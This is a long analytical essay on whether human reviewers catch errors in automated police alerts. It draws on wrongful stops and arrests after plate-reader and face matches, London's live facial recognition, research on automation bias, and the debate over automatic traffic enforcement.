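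But those figures are mostly evidence for using the cameras to find vehicles linked to known crimes, such as cars reported stolen or vehicles that detectives search for after a robbery. They don't show that an unusual journey predicts drug running. Flock has advertised a feature for that kind of prediction, Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when suspect vehicles appear in several states. To defend such a feature, the company would need to say how many of its alerts led to a stop and how many of those stops uncovered a crime.

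In *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026), Flock Safety welcomed a January ruling that upheld the camera programme in Norfolk, Virginia. The drivers who sued objected to the city recording their movements, not to a stop, so the judge had no reason to decide what an alert entitles an officer to do. Flock told the Associated Press that it had paused its pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection and another Homeland Security agency "for now".

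The arrest of David Zayas remains the clearest success for a pattern search. Supporters and critics of the technology both need to know how many other drivers police stopped after similar searches.

### The right plate on the wrong vehicle

List matches have led to some of the most frightening stops, although their errors are easier to catch. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, pointed guns at Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, and made them lie face down in a car park. A plate reader had linked their SUV to a stolen vehicle. It had read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with a Montana plate. In 2024 the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

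An officer could have discovered the error by reading the whole record and looking at the SUV. The same is true of Denise Green's stop in San Francisco in 2009, when police were looking for a truck. The city paid her $495,000. ACLU of Washington (2022) uses Green's case as an example of the harm automated systems can do in policing, but police in both cities already had the information that would have prevented the stop.

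These alerts also affected how much force police used. Officers often treat a suspected stolen car as a "high-risk" stop, in which they draw their guns, order everyone out and handcuff them before asking questions. An ordinary stop on the same mistaken alert could have ended as soon as an officer compared the car with the record.

### Jailed after a face match

A mistaken face match can do more damage because police may arrest the person long after the crime and far from where it happened. Laperruque counts at least three people reported over the past year to have spent months in jail after a false match. One is a man from Charlotte, North Carolina, who blames police in Jacksonville, Florida. Another is a woman who has demanded an apology from police departments in Maryland.

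In the third case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. Facial recognition software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a possible match. A detective compared the bank's pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs, and decided that her features, build and hair matched. Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after children.

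Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. Her lawyer there obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the fraud. Lipps says the police first interviewed her in December. Prosecutors dropped the case a few days later, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and car. Fargo's police chief has acknowledged mistakes, and Lipps has sued the city.

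The detective reviewed the match and could have rejected it. But he checked it by looking at more pictures of Lipps's face, which could repeat the software's mistake, as the line-up may have done in Porcha Woodruff's case. Lipps's bank records could have exposed the mistake because they did not depend on her face. Nothing in the case required police to hurry, so they could have sought the records before the arrest.

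Failure to check face matches is common among the known cases. In January 2025 the Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests that followed face matches and found that police could have ruled out most of the people with basic checks, such as looking into an alibi or comparing tattoos. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Some training may have discouraged officers from looking for signs of a mistake. Laperruque quotes this instruction to officers from a Chicago police presentation: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

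London's police have a much better record with live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces and received roughly 2,000 alerts. By the force's own count, ten of those alerts (about 0.5 per cent) were false. About half led to an arrest, 962 in all.

Matching faces is easier for London's system than it was for Fargo's, because London's compares people in the street with a limited list of known faces, whereas the Fargo search compared a picture of an unknown person with a huge collection. London's officers also speak to the person before deciding whether to arrest them. Someone mistaken for a wanted man can usually show who he is within minutes, which Lipps could not do from a cell in Tennessee.

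### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use face matching to decide whom to hold, as well as whom to look for. An officer using the app Mobile Fortify points a phone at someone's face and receives a name and immigration details from government records. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times.

Laperruque writes that officers may detain people based solely on the app's result. The evidence for this is Bennie Thompson's account of what officials told the House Homeland Security Committee. The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a high matching threshold. A high threshold would reduce false matches, but it wouldn't justify ignoring a birth certificate. If the app is wrong about a US citizen, a document may be the person's only way to prove their citizenship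 at the roadside.

According to testimony in an Oregon court case, officers scanned the face of a woman they had already detained, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The conflicting names were a clear warning, but an officer who scans a person only once will see a single name and no reason to doubt it. The case shows that officers can't safely treat a result from this app as definitive, though it doesn't show that a false match caused an arrest, since the woman was already in custody.

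The raid in that case also began with a lead from ELITE, the program whose data the deportation officer could not describe. According to Laperruque, ELITE gives each address a confidence score for whether the person lives there. An officer could therefore use one system to choose a location and another to identify the people there, without learning much about the evidence behind either result.

### A bag of crisps

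On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty packet in his pocket. Software that scans the school's camera footage for weapons flagged an image of him as showing a possible gun. About twenty minutes later several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisps packet nearby and showed him the image that had triggered the alert.

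At least two groups of people had looked at that picture before the police came. Staff at Omnilert, the company that makes the software, reviewed it and sent it to the school district's safety team. That team decided there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station for help.

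Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to get a person to check the image quickly, and the district's superintendent said much the same. The review did produce the correct answer, but nothing in the process made the police response depend on it, so Allen was no safer than if nobody had looked. A simple remedy would be to send the alert to the principal only after the safety team had confirmed it, or to show the cancellation wherever the alert appeared.

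The police defended their response as appropriate to the information they had. That is reasonable for the officers who came to the school, since somebody had reported a possible gun and they could not safely take time to investigate. For an alert like this, the check has to happen within seconds and before the call to police, because once armed officers arrive, a boy who reaches into his pocket to show them a crisps packet could be in serious danger.

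### The alert that police never received

People can also make the opposite mistake and decide not to act on a correct alert. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence.

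About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided not to because managers concluded that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which its rule at the time required before contacting police. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

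OpenAI told the Canadian government in late February that it had changed its procedures. It would no longer expect a user to reveal a target, a method and a time before it considered a referral, and it would consult experts in mental health and behaviour on difficult cases. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules.

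The rule against automatic action would have allowed that call, because telling police about a threat starts an inquiry. OpenAI arguably erred by requiring nearly as much certainty for a referral as police would need for an emergency intervention. The company could see only the conversations, but police could have checked whether the user had access to guns and whether officers had been to the home before. Officers had once taken guns from the house and later returned them.

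That history also gives reason to doubt that a call would have prevented the attack, since police already knew something of the danger. A lower threshold for referring users to police also carries risks. If one user in 100,000 wrote something similarly alarming in a year, a service with 800 million users would have 8,000 people to assess. Most would never hurt anyone, and some would be writing fiction or asking for help. A visit from armed police can go badly for a person in a mental health crisis. So a lower threshold makes sense only if police treat a referral as a reason to find out more, not as proof that someone is dangerous.

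### How often did anyone investigate?

The table covers the cases in which an alert came before a stop, an arrest or a decision not to call the police. It leaves out the Oregon woman, whom officers scanned after detaining her, and the cases where little is known about what police checked.

| Case | What someone checked before acting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| David Zayas | More journeys, partly from the same cameras | Stop, search and conviction |
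| Alek Schott | His hotel and the person he met, but not why he was travelling | Search that found nothing, then $76 in damages |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo | Nothing on record beyond the federal tip | Arrest without charge |
| Grace Knowles | The record of her journeys | Stop, after which the officer seemed satisfied |
| Denise Green | A blurred photograph of the plate | Guns drawn, handcuffs and a settlement |
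| Brittney Gilliam | Not enough to notice that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle | Guns drawn on a family and a settlement |
| Angela Lipps | Other photographs of her | More than five months in jail |
| Taki Allen | The image, which reviewers correctly rejected | Guns drawn, handcuffs and a search |
| Tumbler Ridge | The attacker's conversations | No call to police before the shooting |

In all nine cases, a person was involved between the alert and the outcome. In the first eight, there is no sign that police had independent evidence of the suspected crime before the stop or arrest. Someone had looked further in several of those eight, but mostly at more of the same kind of data. Only Allen's reviewers were right about an innocent person before police arrived, and their decision did not reach the people who needed it.

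These cases are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails, so these proportions can't be applied to police alerts in general. Reporters and lawyers find out about cases that go wrong, and usually only when the person involved can prove it. Schott had a dashboard camera and a law firm that charged him nothing. He guesses that for every person who sues, a thousand others drive away angry, though nobody can check that number. Alerts that an analyst examines and sensibly closes also go unreported.

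These cases also suggest that some mistakes are much easier to prevent than others. A quick look at the vehicle would have spared Green and Gilliam, and a request for bank records would probably have spared Lipps. Schott's case is harder because the records of his journey were accurate and only their meaning was in doubt. The federal agents could have asked his employer why he had gone to Carrizo Springs, but a call about suspected smuggling might have done him more harm than a short, polite stop.

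## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

People who want a human to review alerts before police act assume that the reviewer will notice when an alert is wrong. If reviewers approve nearly every alert, review adds a delay and gives people someone to blame, but police could still stop almost all the same innocent people, even if every agency followed the rule against automatic action.

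How much a reviewer helps depends on what share of false alerts the reviewer rejects and what share of correct alerts the reviewer accepts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts, 100 of which are correct, and police stop everyone whose alert the reviewer accepts. A lax reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the false alerts and accepts every correct one. A careful reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false alerts but also rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones.

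| | Innocent people stopped | Guilty people stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Lax reviewer | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| Careful reviewer | 180 | 90 | 33% |

The general formula is:

odds of guilt after review = odds before review × a ÷ (1 − r)

Here a is the share of correct alerts accepted and r is the share of false alerts rejected. The lax reviewer multiplies the odds by only 1.05. The careful reviewer multiplies them by 4.5, which shortens them from 9 to 1 against to 2 to 1 against. Those odds might justify a short stop but would be a poor basis for an arrest.

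The same careful reviewer helps less when the machine is more accurate. If 990 of the 1,000 alerts were correct, this reviewer would spare eight innocent people and let 99 guilty ones go. A reviewer who is useful for a pattern search of drivers could therefore make the results of a very accurate list match worse.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assumed without evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

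But in the studies Green collected, people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, and when they overrode one, they often made the decision less accurate. The second flaw in the policies followed from the first. By promising oversight that people can't provide, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the official who approved the result.

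Green proposes moving the main check from the individual official to institutions. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. For example, a county that wanted software to flag suspicious journeys would have to test its officers on alerts it already knew to be right or wrong. If the officers rejected only 5 per cent of the wrong alerts, the county could not present their review as a safeguard.

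This puts the burden of proof in the right place. But a county board that approves a programme knows nothing about the driver the software will later flag, so somebody still has to decide that case. A tired officer can approve an alert without thinking, but can't obtain other evidence, such as a bank record, without some work. Green's objection is therefore stronger against laws that require only a person's approval than against a rule that requires evidence besides the alert.

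### Do people follow machines too readily?

Psychologists first studied this tendency, known as automation bias, in aviation. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

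In three later experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to make decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers called this "selective adherence".

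They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and the ethnic pattern did not appear. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal had made officials more cautious. Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The experiments show that members of the public follow advice selectively, and that officials may do so less when they have reason to worry about it. They don't show that officials would also avoid the ethnic pattern without a recent scandal.

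Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen reported in 2023 on an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers trusted and followed an AI system's recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no measurable difference. Officers like these mainly reject the alerts that surprise them. If an alert concerns a driver whom the officer would have found suspicious anyway, the review adds little, and the officer's prejudices and the software's biases can reinforce each other.

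Few experiments have used real decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a computer's assessment of whether a defendant was likely to miss court or commit another crime. Their analysis, published in 2025, found that seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. This is evidence against assuming that a person always decides less well than an algorithm, though it comes from one county and a simple scoring tool.

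The reviewer's knowledge seems to explain much of this variation. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who sees only the same picture as a more accurate program is therefore poorly placed to correct it.

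### Checking a face after the computer has answered

In a face-matching study, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some pairs carried a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged them to be the same or different. The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well overall with or without labels, so the labels did not make them pay less attention. But a "same" label made them more willing to call two faces a match, whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person.

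In a simulation published in 2025, 149 people compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates from a supposed face search. The researchers had randomly assigned each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. Participants tended to see the strongest resemblance in whichever face had the high score. Training officers to look harder won't help if they are already looking and the score has changed what they count as a likeness.

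Professional experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes either. David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidates produced by software that screened Australian passport applications. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so it is possible to select or train more accurate reviewers.

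Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger (2014) asked people to check whether pairs of faces matched. People who saw mismatches in a tenth of the pairs missed a larger share of them than people who saw mismatches in half. Letting them correct their answers or look at the faces again did not remove the problem. As software improves and its mistakes become rarer, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of them.

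### London's reviewers

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) provides a rare count of reviewers' decisions in the field. It covers six deployments of live facial recognition that researchers watched from the control rooms. When the software matched a passer-by to the watchlist, officers compared the two pictures and decided whether to send a team to stop the person.

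Of 42 usable alerts, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26, but they lost four of the people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the list. Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected alerts. If all 16 were false, the officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53 per cent, leaving out the four people lost in the crowd. By the formula above, that would roughly double the odds that an alert was right, if the officers accepted every correct one. Such a review would be much less effective than the careful reviewer's, but much more effective than approving every alert.

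The average does not show how much officers' responses changed between deployments. Officers accepted all five usable alerts in the first two deployments, and all five were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third, when the software had matched someone to a much older woman. In the fourth, they rejected six of nine. Early briefings may have made officers slower to reject alerts. Officers heard that an alert was never enough by itself, but in one briefing they also heard that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

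The way the work was organised also favoured stopping people, which Fussey and Murray called a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the control room disagreed about a match, their policy was to intervene. They sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street before they had decided, and those officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the control room later judged the match to be poor. In the last deployment, officers on the street had handheld devices that showed them the control room's alerts as well as possible matches too weak to reach the control room. They never refused a stop that the control room requested, but they made several that it had rejected.

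The researchers report that officers stopped the wrong person in three of those overruled cases and arrested a wanted person in a fourth. Had the officers followed the control room's decisions, they would have missed that arrest but spared three innocent people a stop. People will disagree about whether one arrest justifies three mistaken stops, but the officers never deliberately made that trade. A second reviewer who can only overturn decisions not to stop someone increases the number of stops, whatever anyone intended.

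London's system now makes far fewer mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists about 2,400 alerts from January to early September 2026, of which the force classes 13 as false. The software's minimum score for an alert is 0.64, up from 0.55 in the trials, although a newer version of the software may not use the same scale.

Better matching contributed much more to this improvement than human review, which probably contributed little. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that, of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, four were never stopped and officers spoke briefly to the other six. Even if reviewers caught all four of those errors, they stopped 40 per cent of the false alerts before anyone approached the person. That is no better than in 2019, though ten cases are too few to show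 a decline. Without review in the control room, the force would have approached at most four more innocent people that year.

Officers then cleared all six by talking to them on the street, before making any arrest. That check depends on officers accepting the person's proof of identity. In 2024, the cameras wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson. South West Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court and lost. The force said in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers review every alert before any action.

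Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by facial recognition in 2024–25 were from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force's report called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even so, reviewers may be least able to catch such errors, because people are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own.

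Even when a match is correct, officers still have to decide whether to act on it. The log lists 89 alerts from the first ten deployments of 2026 and records only one as false. Fifty led to an arrest and 26 to no action. If every match had triggered an automatic arrest, police would have arrested many people whom officers had correctly identified but saw no reason to hold.

### Cognitive surrender

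In a 2026 essay, Jeffrey Vagle applies the objection to policing in general and argues that AI tools can produce ignorance as well as knowledge. Officers can't see how a program reached its answer, and because it offers a single confident answer, they have less reason to look for others. They come to trust it over their own judgment. When it is wrong, they can say that they relied in good faith on a tool nobody could inspect. The software then becomes an "accountability sink", meaning that no one is held responsible for the mistake.

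The term "cognitive surrender" comes from the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, distinguishes it from delegation in *Cognitive Surrender*, an essay on their paper. Someone who delegates a task to AI still takes responsibility for the answer, while someone who surrenders feels there is nothing left to check. For example, a detective who asks a program for ten possible suspects and then investigates each is delegating, but one who asks for the culprit and writes up the warrant without checking the answer has surrendered.

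Shaw and Nave tested whether people catch an AI assistant's mistakes in three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered reasoning puzzles with the assistant available. The researchers secretly made the assistant give wrong answers to some puzzles. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants in the first experiment scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores but did not eliminate the effect.

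These are among the best recent results on AI advice, and they suggest that a warning to "use your judgment" will not be enough. They don't show how often police officers surrender to AI advice. The participants had little reason to distrust the assistant and no other records to consult, whereas a detective can call an employer. Vagle doesn't give a rate for police either, and relies on wrongful arrests, such as that of Angela Lipps, which don't include the alerts that officers sensibly ignored.

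Some of the essay's other evidence is weaker. Vagle cites a study in which people rated an AI system's moral reasoning above that of humans, and says they did so because they thought the answers came from AI. But participants gave their ratings before they learned that a computer had written any of the answers, so the study shows that they liked the answers, not that they deferred to machines. The points about fluent language and flattery apply to chatbots that draft reports or answer officers' questions, but hardly to face-matching software, which returns photographs.

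The argument about responsibility holds despite these criticisms, and it gives a reason to want a better reviewer. Vagle criticizes police for skipping the investigation that would have exposed the mistake, and department leaders for then avoiding blame by pointing to the tool, but doesn't conclude that people are useless as a check.

### Where reviewers do catch errors

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program that scores each family's risk helps hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

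The workers had information that didn't come from the score. They had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history, so a very high score for a trivial report would have seemed odd. They also made these decisions every day at a desk. A London officer comparing two photographs in a van had little other information, and perhaps a minute to decide before the person disappeared.

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* also found in interviews with front-line officials that outright deference to algorithms was rare. Most officials combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, and the next largest group ignored it. People may not notice or admit that they defer, so interviews are weaker evidence than the Allegheny scores. Still, the interviews suggest that reviewers' distrust of good tools is as real a problem as their trust in bad ones.

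Reviewers in European airline-passenger units rejected at least five matches in six, which shows that review can remove errors on a large scale. Many of those matches were probably between people with similar names, whom reviewers can quickly tell apart by birth date or passport number. The reviewers also had to find grounds for suspicion before they passed a match on, whereas in London an officer who was unsure sent a team.

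### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time above all, because the other requirements depend on it. In a February 2025 interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green made this point about reviewers in general, noting that they often have many cases and a tight schedule. If fifteen minutes is enough to check a journey, the 1,000 alerts in the example above would take 250 hours. An agency that can't spare those hours should raise the cut-off to produce fewer alerts, rather than allow fifteen seconds for each. If a live alert leaves no time for review, officers have to check it while talking to the person, which argues for a short, polite stop that normally ends once the person shows a valid identity document.

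The order of the work also matters. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that participants accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants also liked these designs least. Xu, Shen and colleagues also recommend this kind of deliberate friction in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), but they classified research papers and did not test it on people. For a face match, an officer could compare the pictures without seeing the software's score, with the matched pair mixed in among pairs the software did not match.

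A reviewer needs to see the records that produced the alert, with their dates and sources. An officer can then discover that the stolen vehicle is a motorcycle or that a warrant has expired. In the London trials, one correctly identified man had already been through the courts and was no longer wanted, which an officer could not have learned by examining his face.

A reviewer who has access to the same records still depends on them. The Allegheny workers did well because they also had the caller's account, while participants in the face experiments did badly because they had only the faces. So the reviewer, or an investigator working with the reviewer, should have to look for at least one fact from another source that could prove the alert wrong. For a man accused of a robbery, that might be his work rota for that day, but a second photograph of him would not be independent evidence.

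A reviewer's authority to reject an alert means little if colleagues can ignore the rejection. Software could withhold the alert from officers on the street until the reviewer approves it, and the department could require a supervisor who overrules a rejection to give new evidence. Rejecting an alert should also be at least as easy as approving it. If a rejection takes a written explanation and an approval takes one click, a busy reviewer will learn to approve.

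The reviewer should therefore record reasons for approvals too, before police act. The record should state what the reviewer checked, what pointed to innocence, and why the alert still seemed right. A record written after officers find drugs in a car will make the decision look better than it was. A court can also examine the earlier record, and the agency can use it to learn which kinds of alert keep misleading its staff.

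Finally, the agency has to measure how many false alerts its reviewers reject and how many correct ones they accept. It can't work out either number from the overall rejection rate, so it has to plant some alerts that it already knows to be true or false. Airport security agencies test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Police could mix old alerts that later proved false into a reviewer's work, or put volunteers on a watchlist, as Berlin did in its camera trials. Twenty planted false alerts would be enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the example, since one would be expected to reject one of them and the other sixteen. Planting false alerts regularly would also make them less rare, which the face experiments suggest would help reviewers catch the ones that weren't planted.

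## Are there penalties a machine should be allowed to impose by itself?

Careful review takes time and staff, which some offences may not justify. If a roadside camera records a car at 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone, an investigator has little left to find out. Taipale never defined "significant adverse consequence", so even under his rule it is unclear whether a $50 fine counts as one. A stricter rule that required a person to approve every penalty before it took effect would also have drawbacks.

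### The case against an absolute rule

Police officers choose whom to stop and whom to let off, and they don't always choose fairly. Brenneis (2019), in *Some bias is evident when ticketing speeders in Burlington, Vermont*, examined 4,089 speeding stops between 2012 and 2017 and found that young drivers, men and non-white drivers were more likely than others to get a ticket instead of a warning. A camera that tickets every car going more than ten miles an hour over the limit removes the choice between a ticket and a warning.

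The law professor Elizabeth Joh used this to argue for taking traffic enforcement away from officers. Courts had declined to look into officers' motives, and political pressure had produced a lot of data but little change. *Discretionless Policing* (Joh, 2007) proposed a technical solution based on a federal plan for cars that would constantly transmit their speed and location to roadside units. Joh judged that a machine could deal with six of the seven reasons police most often gave for stopping drivers, including speeding, illegal turns and vehicle defects. The federal plans did not mention the seventh, seat belts.

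Joh's main example was Whren v. United States (1996), the case that lets police use a traffic violation as a pretext for a stop. Plainclothes vice officers in Washington stopped two Black men for turning without signalling and driving off too fast, then arrested them on drug charges. Under automatic enforcement, the driver would have received a ticket in the post, and the officers would have needed grounds to suspect a drug crime to stop him.

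This matters for data mining because many of the stops described earlier, including Alek Schott's, depended on the same pretext. If machines handled traffic offences, police would have to justify such stops by the tip that prompted them. An automatic penalty for a minor offence could make it harder for police to act on an alert about a serious one. But this would work only if police also gave up most traffic stops, as Joh recognised. A city that installed cameras and kept its patrols unchanged would only add enforcement.

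Speed is another reason to let a machine act. Money that a customer sends to a fraudster may be gone before an analyst opens the file. A brief, mild action can be worth taking even when the alert is probably wrong, according to the cut-off formula given earlier.

Human checks also take time that police could spend on other work. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes an officer in Modesto, California, who spent a few hours each day checking about 40 cars that red-light cameras had flagged. At five minutes a case, a city with five million flagged cars a year would need about 230 full-time officers to check them.

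Some writers would go further and prevent the offence. Michael Rich, who argued that an alert is not enough for a stop, called drunk driving "low hanging fruit" for technology that makes a crime impossible, though he expected constitutional difficulties. Americans have resisted such devices before. In 1973 federal regulators required that new cars not start until the people in front had buckled their seat belts, and Congress barred the requirement a year later. Joh quoted the criminologist Ronald Clarke's guess that people want a "sporting chance" of getting away with everyday offences. Joh accepted that this wish might defeat automatic enforcement politically but did not think it was a good reason to reject such enforcement.

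Traffic cameras are less neutral than they look, because people choose where to put them. *Speeding into the Future*, an article from the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, notes that supporters have praised them as "racially neutral". The Appeal's *Key Challenges for Automated Traffic Enforcement* cites research from Washington, DC, which found that communities of colour can bear the brunt of the tickets. A camera on a wide, fast road through a poor district may ticket every speeding driver there by the same rule, while speeding drivers on a similar road across town get no tickets because it has no camera. This bias is easier to find than an officer's, because anyone can compare a map of the cameras with a map of crashes.

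Joh later became more cautious about automation in general. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019), she warned that officers could lose core skills and asked whether the benefits were worth a loss of social contact between police and the public.

### How a camera produces a ticket

At a typical red-light camera, sensors in the road measure the speed of each car that approaches the junction. If a car crosses above a set speed while the light is red, the camera takes one or two photographs, though many systems allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second after the light changes. Software or a clerk then looks up the number plate, a technician checks that the photographs are clear, and the registered owner receives them with a fine.

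Even this most familiar of automatic penalties usually involves a person, but the laws differ on who it must be.

| Place | Who must act before the driver or owner gets a ticket |
|---|---|
| Iowa City, 2013 ordinance | An officer at the scene, who sees the offence and issues the ticket in person |
| California, traditional red-light ticket | A police officer or a qualified employee of a police agency |
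| Maryland, speed cameras | A police officer, who inspects the images and signs a statement |
| Florida, red-light cameras | An officer, though a contractor may sort the images first |
| New York City | A city technician, who inspects the images and signs a certificate |

The Modesto officer rejected about 20 per cent of the cases the camera company sent him. He dismissed a case if he couldn't identify the driver, the picture was poor, a large vehicle hid the line on the road, or the violation was "just real close", so the 20 per cent is not the cameras' error rate. Where the law fines the owner, as in New York, he would not have needed to identify the driver. Still, a fully automatic system would have sent out about eight more doubtful tickets a day.

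Cameras make mistakes, and reviewers can miss them. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that Baltimore had ticketed a driver for going 38 miles an hour in a 25 zone, although the city's video showed the car stopped at a red light. Maryland law required a police officer to approve that ticket. An audit made public in 2014 found errors in more than 10 per cent of the Baltimore tickets it sampled. By then, the city had shut its cameras down.

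The driver could prove the mistake because he had the same evidence as the city. A car going 38 miles an hour covers about 28 feet in half a second, so two photographs taken half a second apart should show it in different places. A second program could compare the photographs for every ticket, probably more reliably than an officer with hundreds to approve.

There is good evidence that speed cameras prevent harm. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies found that crashes near cameras fell by 8 to 49 per cent, although the reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best. The tickets themselves also seem to reduce speeding. Near Prague, a radar system ticketed only drivers at least 14 kilometres an hour over the limit. Those who got a ticket cut the share of their trips above the limit from 30 to 20 per cent.

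Red-light cameras have a weaker record. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that after Houston's voters had the city's cameras turned off, side-on collisions rose by 26 per cent and other crashes fell by 18 per cent. Drivers who brake hard to avoid a ticket are more likely to be hit from behind. Total crashes and injuries did not clearly change, so the cameras may have done little for safety even if they identified offenders accurately.

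### A measured offence and an inferred one

A speed camera records the offense itself, whereas the plate readers in Westchester County recorded David Zayas's car on lawful trips, from which police inferred a crime. Police can test a radar against a car of known speed, but they have no similar test for a theory about how drug couriers drive.

Speeding is also common, which reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose one driver in twenty is speeding, and a camera correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of both speeding and law-abiding drivers. About 98 per cent of its tickets will be correct. In Taipale's example, a program with the same accuracy was right about only 1 per cent of the people it flagged as terrorists.

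Europe's data-protection regulators made a similar distinction in guidance adopted in 2018. They treated a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision that need not involve profiling. The decision would involve profiling if the authorities tracked a person's driving habits over time and used them to set the fine.

Even a good camera measures only the car, so someone still has to work out who was driving, unless the law makes the owner responsible and lets them name another driver. Someone also has to decide what the measurement means in law, which is harder than it sounds.

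### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Lisa Shay, an engineer at the US military academy at West Point, tested this with Hartzog, Conti and John Nelson. They recorded a Toyota Prius's speed on an hour-long commute and matched it with the speed limits along the route. They then asked 52 programmers, who were not allowed to collaborate, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were computer science students and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

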